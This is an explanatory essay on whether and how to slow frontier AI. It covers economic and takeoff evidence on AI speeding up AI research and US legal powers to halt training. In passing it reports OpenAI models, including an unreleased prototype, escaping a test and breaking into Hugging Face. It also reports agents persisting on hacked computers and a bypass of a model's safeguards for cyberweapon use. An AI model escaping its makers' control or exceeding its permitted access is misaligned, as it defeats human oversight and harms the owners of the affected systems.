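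They therefore recommend resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. For example, email filters can catch fraudulent messages whether a person or an AI wrote them, while a model often can't tell whether a message it drafts is marketing or fraud. They oppose trying to confine powerful AI to a few companies, because this concentrates power and creates single points of failure.

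The economic evidence from 2026 mostly supports people who hold this view. AI has not caused mass unemployment, and hospitals still employ radiologists. OpenAI and Anthropic have grown very fast, but the $100 billion in annualized revenue they had reached by July is less than a tenth of a percent of world economic output, so their growth is compatible with slow change in the economy as a whole.

Their account works less well inside the AI companies, where a takeoff would start and the usual obstacles to adoption are weakest. A laboratory that uses its own model to write code doesn't need a regulator's approval and has few old habits to overcome. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's new code, and METR found that AI was speeding up the company's progress considerably, though how far this acceleration will go is a separate question. If AI changes AI research years before it changes hospitals,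 slow adoption elsewhere won't provide much warning.

The July incident partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view. OpenAI had left its usual safeguards off, so ordinary precautions might have prevented the break-in, as they would expect. But the incident weakens their argument that slow adoption protects society. One of the models was an unreleased prototype, and slow adoption of new products does nothing to stop a model from breaking out of its maker's test.

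The economic evidence best supports the claim that adoption is slow, but slow adoption also makes it harder to achieve resilience, the policy that Narayanan and Kapoor want. Anthropic's Mythos model found flaws in widely used software faster than people could fix them. An attacker can start using a new tool the same day, while a hospital may need months to test and install a repair. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly answer that governments should spend more on repairs. That would help even if governments didn't slow AI down, but it would work better with more time.

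In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote an essay with Lifland, Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who expect a much faster takeoff. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until someone built a strong form of AGI, and that such an AGI would not be normal if it arrived and spread in the near future. They also agreed that alignment was unsolved, that transparency and auditing were useful, and that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion. So Narayanan and Kapoor can accept a good deal of oversight, but they doubt that strong AGI is close. A reader who thinks it is close can't rely on their argument against slowing down.

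### The cost of lost progress

The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that slowing AI would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, which he called "a form of murder." Trump makes an economic argument, saying that AI creates "tremendous amounts of jobs and money." Both think that a slowdown would harm people, even though nobody can identify them.

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones modeled whether to continue AI development. In his model, AI makes consumption grow at a rate *g* but carries a probability *δ* of extinction each year. Continuing for another year is worthwhile as long as *g* is greater than *δ* × *v*, where *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In one of his examples, *g* is 10 percent, *δ* is 1 percent and *v* starts at 6, so *δ* × *v* starts at 6 percent and continuing is worthwhile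 at first.

Life becomes more valuable as people get richer, so they should eventually stop. If every doubling of income is equally valuable, they continue for 40 years, become about 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra income loses its value faster, they stop after about four and a half years and accept a risk of about 4 percent. Jones found that they would accept much more risk if AI also made people live longer, because a longer life is better compensation for a risk of death than more consumption.

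Few people would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction, which may be a reason to distrust the assumption behind it. Even so, the model shows how someone can take extinction seriously and still want to continue. It also assumes that people can stop whenever they like and that stopping ends the danger. Supporters of a ban reject this because a superintelligence might not let anyone stop it.

The same numbers can support pacing. At full speed, the net gain (*g* − *δ* × *v*) is 4 percent a year. If pacing cut growth to 9 percent and the risk to 0.5 percent, the net gain would rise to 6 percent. If it cut growth to 8 percent and left the risk unchanged, the net gain would fall to 2 percent. Someone who cares mainly about progress should ask how much safety a rule provides for each year of progress lost. They could accept security testing that runs alongside development, and might accept a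 short wait if researchers used the time well.

### Distrust of government power

To stop AI research, a government would need to monitor every large data center and decide who may use a very powerful technology. Officials could use that power against a company they disliked, or exempt their own military and intelligence agencies. The power may also outlast the emergency, because the staff of the agency enforcing the ban and the companies that have learned to work with it would have reasons to keep the agency.

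Even honest officials may be too cautious. Milton and Rose Friedman made this argument about drug regulation in *Free to Choose* (1980). An official who approves a harmful drug faces public blame, while one who delays a useful drug rarely does, because the patients who die waiting don't know what would have saved them. An AI regulator would have similar incentives. The argument is weaker for irreversible disasters, where extra caution is worth more, but it is a good reason to worry about excessive caution in routine approvals of ordinary models.

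The government already intervenes without a law written for the purpose, which weakens this case against passing one. In June, the Commerce Department restricted access to Anthropic's newest models. In September, Trump claimed that his administration had stopped "AI people" from "doing bad things", without explaining what they had done. He also wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "strong and smart" president with a high IQ. In *All Hail the Superior Intelligence?*, Cash (2026) asks why Trump seems to think that he alone should govern AI. Anyone who distrusts concentrated power should find presidential discretion worse than a public rule that companies can challenge in court.

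People who distrust government have reason to want limits on officials as well as on companies. They could support a narrow law that states what officials may demand, requires published reasons for any order, allows quick appeals and expires unless Congress renews it. Many could also accept disclosure rules and whistleblower protections, which give outsiders information without giving officials a veto. A general power to delay or forbid training is much harder to limit this way, because officials would have to judge a model's dangers before anyone had seen what it could do.

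## Whether the evidence shows a takeoff

People who think AI is a normal technology and people who think a takeoff has begun can agree that AI writes most of the code at some AI companies. They disagree about what to expect next. In a takeoff, models should improve more each year than they used to, at several companies and on messy work as well as on tests with clear answers. If AI is a normal technology, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, it should take over more and more tasks, but progress should stay close to its old trend because the need for chips, human review and human judgment slows it.

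The other views depend less on the answer. IFP's plan suits either result, since its restrictions begin only at a threshold. Slow progress would weaken Sanders's claim that Congress must act at once, but not his case for a ban, which rests on his belief that nobody could control a superintelligence. Amodei's view depends more on the answer than these two do, because faster progress was one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down.

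### Eight times as much code

In June Anthropic reported that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had from 2021 to 2025. The company said this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because the figure is based on the number of lines, regardless of quality. In a March poll of 130 of its research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the Mythos model as they would have with no AI. Anthropic thought this estimate was somewhat too high.

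Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated how much eight times as much code would speed up research. Suppose researchers spent half their time coding before they had AI. In a standard economic model, their output is code^0.5 × other work^0.5, so eight times as much code with the same amount of other work gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times the output. But research also needs chips for experiments. Kwa borrows an estimate that research speed is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, so 2.8 times the labor on the same chips makes research only about 1.8 times as fast.

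The true figure could be lower. In a METR trial in early 2025, programmers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code has lengthened by a factor near the middle of that range, the useful amount is about 4.4 times what it was, and Kwa's estimate of the increase in researchers' output falls to around 2 times. Some of the new code is also barely useful, such as a tool for diagramming a project's tasks that nobody would have written by hand. Kwa still thinks researchers' output has more than doubled and considers 2.5 times a reasonable guess, though some of his colleagues disagree.

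Surveys don't settle whether a takeoff has begun. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they had in mind an earlier METR study in which programmers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had slowed them down by about as much. Experiments are also getting harder to run. In February METR (2026) reported that 30 to 50 percent of the developers it surveyed had withheld some tasks from its latest study because they didn't want to do them without AI. The study therefore missed some of the tasks on which AI helps most.

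### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic measured automation separately in September. Globaia, a website that charts published data on AI, reports that the company divided the work of making its models into 378 kinds of task and had Claude rate how much of each Claude did. Claude counted as leading a task if it did most of it from a general request and a person approved the result. It led 1 percent of the work in March and 26 percent by August, but it did none of the tasks entirely on its own. Although Claude was rating its own contribution, its ratings matched those of staff exactly 59 percent of the time, more often than two staff members rating the same task matched each other (35 percent).

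By Amdahl's law, as long as people do part of the work on a project, they limit how much AI can speed it up. Even if AI did 80 percent of a 100-day project instantly, the rest would still take 20 days, a fivefold speedup. If AI does a share *f* of the work, the maximum speedup is 1 / (1 − *f*), which is 100-fold at 99 percent, so automating the last few tasks matters much more than automating the first few.

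Coding is only part of research, so the 80 percent in this example does not correspond to Claude's share of Anthropic's code. If coding is half the work and AI does 80 percent of the coding instantly, it removes 40 percent of the total work, which limits the speedup to about 1.7 times.

Researchers can also change what they do. Kwa points out that if they needed code and other work in fixed proportions, code per person could at most double, however fast AI wrote it. It actually rose eightfold, so either they have found good uses for more code or they are producing a lot they don't need.

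METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a forecast that IFP cites, uses the same formula. Kwa built the model in about 15 hours from eight parameters, most of them educated guesses. He assumed that AI could already do 25 to 50 percent of AI research in January 2026, that compute would grow 2.6 times a year until 2029, and that the efficiency of AI software was improving fivefold a year. In the median simulation, AI does over 99 percent of the work by 2032. Some of his assumptions are deliberately cautious, such as that automation never reaches 100 percent. The date depends most on how quickly better models lead to more automation and how quickly further improvements become harder to find. Kwa doesn't put much weight on the exact date. The model projects present trends forward, so it isn't evidence that they will continue.

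### Research judgment

People have kept control of which experiments to run for longer than they kept control of the code. Anthropic's June article included an early test of how well models make such choices. The company found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unproductive direction, and asked various models what they would have done next. A separate Claude that knew how the session ended judged the Mythos model's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for the best model of November 2025. But on 127 other occasions, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 percent of the time. The test shows that Claude could often correct a researcher's mistake, but not that it had better judgment than the researchers overall.

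In another experiment, which Anthropic published in April, Claude agents worked on the open AI safety problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They tried to close the gap between how well the weak supervisor did on its own and how well the strong model did after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute.

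This result supports the prediction of a takeoff more than the test of single steps does, because the agents carried out a whole project. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

AI did worse on a test of judgment alone. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) had models compare 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and checked their choices against those of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and an estimated 77 percent for a human researcher. If AI remains better at reaching measurable goals than at judging which safety projects are worthwhile, automation could speed up capability research more than the safety research that has to keep up with it.

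### Whether capabilities are growing faster

Capabilities could stay on their old trend even if AI wrote far more code and did far more of the research, for instance because each improvement was harder to find than the last. Only measurements of the models' capabilities can show whether they are still on that trend.

METR's best-known measure is the length of the tasks that AI can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. It rose from about two seconds in 2019 to roughly 17 hours in April 2026. Progress on this measure has already sped up once, from a doubling every seven months to one about every 129 days since 2023. A steady doubling every four months would be very fast, but it wouldn't be a further speedup. The test is also running out of long tasks, and METR considers results above 16 hours unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added in *AI R&D-relevant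 model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 20, 2026) that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

Epoch AI combines more than 50 tests into one index, and found that the best score had grown 90 percent faster since April 2024 than in the two years before. The change came at about the time companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. In a related analysis, Epoch AI warned that progress may have sped up less on tasks whose results are hard to check. IFP reports that as of August 2026, Epoch's tests showed no recent speedup. This is evidence against a takeoff in 2026, although progress was continuing at the faster pace that began in 2024.

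Epoch has since given Claude Fable 5.2, which came out in November, a score of 174. Gemini 3 Pro had scored about 154 a year earlier, so the top of the index rose by about 20 points in a year. Between June 2024 and August 2025 it rose by about 18 points a year, judging by the two models that Epoch uses to fix the scale. Epoch sometimes revises old scores by a few points, so the difference between the two rates is too small to mean much.

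The best evidence on the other side is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Until October 2025, Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15 points a year on the company's own version of Epoch's index. Since then they have gained about 29 a year, 1.9 times the earlier pace (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the speedup. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current speedup, but thinks other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

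*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR's estimate of Anthropic's speedup depends heavily on method. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 with different ways of analyzing the tests, most of which have clear answers, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports two possible reasons METR gives for the 1.4 figure: Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated the frontier, or other companies may have tuned their models more closely to the tests.

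METR and Epoch could both be right, because Epoch compares public models from every company while METR followed one company's models, including unreleased ones. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the public models alone fit a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise steady pace, but he thinks the internal models rule that out. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate only from about 1.7 to 1.9, however, so they explain just part of the disagreement. Anthropic catching up with its rivals may explain some of the rest, since that would look like a takeoff inside the company even if the industry as a whole were not taking off.

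Amodei offered less evidence for his claim in September that AI had sped up since the summer. He gave no figures but linked to accounts by OpenAI and Anthropic of how AI helps to build AI. Anthropic's account dates from June, too early to show what changed over the summer. METR's later work also points to a speedup, but one that began several months earlier than he said.

### A single jump or a loop

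A doubling in the pace of progress could be a one-time gain or the start of a feedback loop. Todd faced a similar question in the spring, when Mythos scored above the trend in agentic coding. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, he wrote that this might be a fluke, since one model should barely change an estimate of the trend. METR has data on more models, but not enough to show whether the pace is still rising.

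If Anthropic's present pace holds, 2027 will bring about two years of progress at the old rate, compared with four to five years' worth in the AI Futures Project's model, where each gain speeds up the next. The group calculates that AI alone is speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. In August, even its most bullish member gave a pace this fast less than a 4 percent chance. After METR's assessment, all six of the group's authors expected AI that can do all the coding and match the best researchers' judgment at some point in 2027. These forecasts come from a model that already assumes each gain speeds up the next, so they don't help establish whether that is happening.

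METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though it changed its mind about this several times during the work. The evidence as a whole makes a speedup at Anthropic likely and a wider one plausible, but it doesn't yet show that progress is self-reinforcing. The clearest sign of that would be a pace that kept rising through 2027, for example from twice the old rate to three times.

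### Who holds the data

Most of the evidence about automated research comes from Anthropic or from people it allowed inside. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, wrote that the big AI companies were "all jumping on the 'recursive self-improvement' hype train." Scientific American noted that Anthropic's June article appeared days after the company confidentially filed to go public. A company preparing to sell shares gains if investors believe its products will soon improve themselves.

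A company can also have reasons to play down its progress, for example when a high figure would cross a limit in its own safety policy. Anthropic's public risk report in August acknowledged a large speedup from AI but put it below a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain, with a central estimate just below 2 and the caveat that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private version's leading indicators. The public statement was more reassuring than the private one, though this doesn't prove bad faith, since Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. In May, METR (2026) had already found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research, partly because it relied on a weak staff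 survey.

METR's own assessment deserves more trust than a company's because METR took no payment, apart from free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analyzing data. But readers can't check the assessment, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team hadn't expected to find much acceleration, which is one reason to believe its assessment anyway.

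Outsiders know less about the other companies than about Anthropic. If automation were speeding up research at OpenAI or Google DeepMind but the effect were not yet visible in their public models, the evidence published about Anthropic would not show it.

### Indicators that could trigger action

To tie a policy to evidence, a government would need an indicator that outsiders can check, that a company can't easily manipulate, and that changes before serious harm occurs.

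| Indicator | Recent figure | Main weakness as a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Code per engineer | 8 times the 2021–2025 average at Anthropic | Rises when code is merely longer |
| Length of task AI completes half the time | About 17 hours in April 2026 | The test has too few long tasks |
| Share of AI research that AI leads | 26 percent at Anthropic in August 2026 | The company rates itself |
| Choice of the next research step | Claude's preferred to the researcher's 64 percent of the time in April 2026 | Covers only moments when the researcher had gone off course |
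| Growth in capability scores | 1.9 times the earlier pace at Anthropic | Requires access to unreleased models |

Growth in capability scores is the closest measure of a takeoff, but whether a company has crossed a threshold can depend on how the threshold is worded. Anthropic's standard in April was a sustained doubling, attributable to AI, in its overall pace of progress. METR estimates that the overall pace has roughly doubled. AI's own contribution is about 1.7 times, so Anthropic would be near the threshold if all causes counted and below it if only AI did.

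Kwa gives a good reason to count every cause of faster research, not only AI. Suppose a company's compute grows eightfold in two years while AI makes its researchers 3.5 times as productive. Under the formula he uses, research would be about five times as fast, but AI's contribution would have only just reached a factor of 2. A government worried about whether safety work can keep up should care about the fivefold increase, whatever caused it.

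Someone outside the company also has to decide when it has crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed low catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra, quoted by Mowshowitz, thinks Anthropic has also crossed a threshold for "dramatic acceleration."

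### Whether to wait for proof

METR published that review on November 5, 16 weeks after the date of the models it covered, even though the company was cooperating. If the length of the tasks that AI can complete doubles every 129 days, it would have grown by more than 80 percent in that time.

Statistical uncertainty also delays the detection of faster growth. The range of uncertainty around one model's score on Epoch's index can be about 7 points wide. If growth rises from 15 to 29 points a year, the gap between the new trend and the old one grows by 14 points a year, so it takes about six months to match the uncertainty in a single score. Averaging several models would shorten this somewhat. But if the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, a government that waited six months for a clear result would see at least as much progress in that time as two years would have brought at the old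 rate.

Waiting for more evidence can still be reasonable, because acting on a false alarm also does harm. A rule triggered by any one impressive model might have halted research over a fluke. How much evidence a government should demand depends on the policy it is considering, and a ban requires more evidence than a short waiting period.

Asking for proof before requiring companies to disclose their data makes much less sense, because any proof would be in that data. A government could set two thresholds for the growth of capabilities, a lower one that would give inspectors access to a company's internal scores and a higher one that would limit its research. If the lower threshold were 1.3 times the old pace, METR's central estimate would cross it, even with other companies' models included.

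## What a government could lawfully do at once

A government that acts before it has proof still needs legal authority. In June 2026, US officials cut off users' access to two frontier models within hours. Stopping a company from training a model would be much harder, because no federal law was written for that purpose and the emergency statutes are poorly suited to it.

### What declaring an emergency does

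Sanders's speech calling AI a national emergency had no legal effect. Even a president's formal declaration under the National Emergencies Act of 1976 does little by itself. It makes available well over a hundred special powers that Congress has placed in other laws, and the president must name the ones he intends to use. Congress wrote none of them with AI in mind. A president who declared an AI emergency would still have to find a statute that allowed the order he wanted to give.

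Emergencies are easier to declare than to end. Each one lapses after a year unless the president renews it with a notice. Congress can end one early only by a joint resolution, which the president can veto. In 2019 both chambers voted to end the emergency President Trump had declared at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution. The emergency President Carter declared in 1979 over the Iranian hostage crisis is still in effect.

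### Economic powers and the tariff decision

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), passed in 1977, is the broadest of these laws. It lets a president investigate, regulate or prohibit many kinds of transaction, including the use of property. A ban on using certain chips for training would fall within those powers, but two of the act's conditions would be hard to meet. The threat must come largely from outside the United States, and a foreign country or citizen must have an interest in the property.

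A model that an American company trains in Texas would be hard to call a foreign threat. A president could cite the risk that foreign spies would steal it, but that risk would be a stronger reason to guard the model than to stop its training. Because of the condition about property, an order might reach a data center that a foreign fund partly owned but miss an equally dangerous one that an American company owned outright.

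On February 20, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. The government had relied on the words "regulate" and "importation" in the statute. The majority answered that the power to regulate doesn't include the power to tax, and that Congress names tariffs explicitly when it lets a president impose them.

That holding does not settle whether a president could stop a training run, since IEEPA explicitly includes a power to prohibit. But the majority also described the act's powers as tools for "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce," and research inside an American laboratory is hard to describe as foreign commerce.

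Three of the six, led by Chief Justice Roberts, went further and applied the major questions doctrine, which requires officials who claim a power of great economic or political importance to show that Congress clearly granted it. Roberts wrote that emergency laws are no exception. He counted it against the tariffs that no president had used IEEPA to impose them in half a century. No president has used it to halt domestic research either. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) explains that this part of the opinion doesn't bind lower courts, because Justice Kagan and two others thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. The three dissenters would have allowed the tariffs, partly because tariffs concern foreign affairs, but that argument would help a president less in a case about domestic research. An IEEPA order to stop training would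 probably lose in court, though different justices might reject it for different reasons.

The government might not lose quickly in court. Lower courts ruled against the worldwide tariffs announced in April 2025 but let them continue during the appeal, so they lasted more than ten months. But when President Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 without a statute behind him, the Supreme Court stopped him in only 55 days.

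### The Defense Production Act

The president can use the Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, without a declared emergency or a foreign threat. Under the act, the president can require companies to fill orders for national defense before any others, and can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" for the same purpose. Presidents have mostly used it to increase the supply of something, such as ventilators in 2020.

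The act could slow a training run indirectly. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute, and the government places priority orders for 60 of them to find and repair flaws in power grids and hospitals. The company must fill those orders first, which leaves 40 units for everything else, including research. This resembles the compute shares that the AI Futures Project proposed, but the government would have to pay for the 60 units, and the company could still protect its research by giving ordinary customers less compute.

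A direct order to stop would rely on the allocation power in the Defense Production Act. Under Commerce Department regulations, an allocation order can require a company to reduce production or stop using a facility for some purpose. In April 2020 the government used this power to keep scarce masks and gloves from leaving the country. The wording fits a halt better than IEEPA's does, but a judge who followed Roberts would ask whether Congress, which passed the act in 1950 to increase military production, had clearly authorized presidents to close down a line of research. The penalty is also small, at most a $10,000 fine and a year in prison, though the prison term might worry an executive. Most of the act, including these powers, expires unless Congress keeps renewing it.

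The Defense Production Act may be most useful for AI as a way to demand information. In 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that used the Act to make companies report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before any court had ruled on it. A president who wanted to know whether a takeoff had begun could issue a similar order, which would have a much better chance in court than an order to stop AI development.

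### What the Trump administration did in 2026

On June 2, Trump signed an executive order asking companies to voluntarily submit powerful models for a 30-day review before release. Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign national could use the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone within hours.

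The two sides disagreed about why this was necessary. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports Sacks's account that a partner trusted by both sides, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards that made the model usable as a cyberweapon. Sacks said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found a few minor flaws that other public models could also find. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness".

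On June 26, a second letter allowed certain "trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign staff to use Mythos 5 again. Four days later, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, as Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reported. The episode lasted 18 days.

The White House asked OpenAI, but did not order it, to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners, and OpenAI agreed. NBC Palm Springs' *White House Requests OpenAI Restrict Release of New GPT 5.6 Model* (2026) says officials approved access one customer at a time, and that Altman told his staff this was not the long-term arrangement the company wanted. In September the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold models back from British government testers until US systems were secure (Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models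 From British Testers*, 2026).

HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) asks how voluntary such a review is, given what had just happened to Anthropic, which had also shown the government its model in advance. A company that has seen a rival lose its best products overnight has a strong reason to agree to whatever officials ask. Requests also leave courts less to review, because there may be no order to challenge.

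### Whether using a model is an export

The June letter cited two sources of authority. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department tell a company it needs a license when goods or technology might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Officials had used similar letters to block sales of Nvidia's chips to China.

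Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls a worldwide license requirement on these grounds unprecedented. The regulation concerns particular countries, but the letter covered every foreign person, including Canadian accountants. A more basic problem is that the department had said in three published opinions since 2009 that using software remotely is not an export. Customers use Claude remotely, receiving answers while the model stays on Anthropic's servers. In January, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the law didn't already cover it.

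The government's best reply is that access could be a slow way to export a model, because foreign companies could use distillation, which means asking the model a huge number of questions and training a copy on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this reply would probably fail, because the regulations don't treat giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though engineers can work backward from it to something like its source code. The essay argues that IEEPA would be an even weaker basis, because Congress has barred presidents from using it to restrict "informational materials".

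An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, but the department lifted the controls a week later, which may leave the court with nothing to decide. Congress has also exempted most export-control decisions from the usual rules that let courts review agency actions.

Even if the theory is sound, it lets the government control who uses a model, not whether a company builds one. American citizens at Anthropic could have kept training the model's successor throughout those 18 days. An order covering a model's weights would disrupt research more, since many of the company's researchers are foreign, but Rozenshtein points out that it might shut out the people who could fix the problem.

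### State and European powers

American state laws are clearer but weaker. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and protects whistleblowers. Companies must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Violations carry fines of up to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets the ordinary deadline at 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect the same day, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028.

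These laws mainly require disclosure, and none limits what a company may train. The fines are small for companies of this size, since $1 million is 0.002 percent of $50 billion in revenue.

The European Union can do more. Its AI Act covers general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test such a model itself and require its maker to reduce a serious risk. It can also require the maker to restrict the model in Europe or withdraw it from the market. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with $50 billion in revenue, that is $1.5 billion.

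The Commission's power depends on the European market. A company that wants to sell a model in Europe has to follow the Commission's rules, but the Commission can't stop a laboratory in California from training a model and using it only for its own research, which is the use that matters most in a takeoff.

### Bills for an emergency shutdown

On July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, Representatives Ted Lieu (D-California) and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas) introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) says developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) adds that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies.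 Other members of Congress have introduced similar bills.

Shutting down a model that runs only on its maker's computers is technically feasible, as Anthropic showed in June when it switched off two models in an evening. Being able to limit a model without shutting it down matters too, because hospitals and banks increasingly depend on these models and a sudden shutdown could hurt people. For example, officials could cut off a model's internet access while it kept answering doctors' questions.

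An off switch is much less useful once a model has left its maker's control. Nobody can recall a model whose weights are public or stolen, and agents that have broken into other companies' computers may keep running there after their maker turns off the original. The FBI has obtained warrants several times to remove malicious software from hacked computers across the country, including routers that Chinese hackers had taken over. The government could use the same method against AI agents with a judge's approval and no new law, although an AI that kept moving between computers would be harder to remove than an ordinary program.

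A shutdown law also would not slow research, because it would only let officials stop a particular system that was doing harm or about to. A limit on automated research, by contrast, would apply for years to systems that had caused no harm. Amodei's proposed statute would cover both, and Congress could pass the shutdown power separately.

### Whether companies may agree to slow down

Companies could act together without waiting for a government, if antitrust law let them. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Judges condemn some agreements almost automatically, such as those that fix prices or limit output, and weigh the benefits and harms of others. A promise by rivals not to sell better products for a year looks much like a limit on output. Anyone it injures can sue for three times their losses, and consumers have already sued four companies over the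 alleged slowdown pact.

Good intentions are a weak defense in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was dangerous, because Congress had already decided in favor of competition. AI companies that said racing was too risky would be making nearly the same argument. They would have more success with a shared safety standard, such as a test every model must pass before release, since courts have long accepted product standards that an industry writes through a fair and open process.

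There are several lawful ways around the antitrust problem. Companies may jointly ask Congress to set the limit by law, which would make an agreement among them unnecessary. The Justice Department can state in advance that it doesn't intend to challenge a plan, although private parties could still sue. The most promising route is a section of the Defense Production Act that doesn't expire. It lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors for national defense, and companies that follow one have a defense against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that no agreement less harmful to competition would work, and officials monitor the meetings. The government used this section in 2020 to let suppliers coordinate deliveries of medical equipment.

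National defense includes protecting critical infrastructure, so an agreement to guard model weights would easily qualify. An agreement to slow research would be harder to justify, but joining would be voluntary, so it would be less likely than an order to be challenged in court. An administration that wanted companies to slow down voluntarily, as Sacks suggests, could offer them this protection without new legislation.

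### How fast Congress has acted

A new statute would be the soundest basis for limiting training. Suppose AI capabilities double every three months, somewhat faster than the 129-day doubling time that METR measures for task length. In *t* days, they would grow by a factor of about 2^(*t*/91).

| Crisis and law | Days from crisis to signature | Doublings | Growth in capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
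| Lehman Brothers' collapse, 2008: bank rescue | 18 | 0.2 | 1.1 times |
| September 11 attacks, 2001: Patriot Act | 45 | 0.5 | 1.4 times |
| Enron's bankruptcy, 2001: Sarbanes–Oxley Act | 240 | 2.6 | 6 times |
| Lehman Brothers' collapse, 2008: Dodd–Frank Act | 674 | 7.4 | about 170 times |

In the 2008 financial crisis, Congress took 18 days to give the Treasury $700 billion to rescue banks, and 22 months to write new rules for them. Congress acts fastest when it gives money or broad powers to existing officials. Designing a new regulator takes longer, and the regulator then has to write its own rules. Agencies can skip public comment on new rules in an emergency, but courts check whether they had good reason to.

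A trend that doubles every three months would double six more times during the 18-month delay before the SAFE AI Act took effect. Few trends keep up that pace, so such figures shouldn't be taken literally, but Congress could still lose more time waiting for a law to take effect than debating it.

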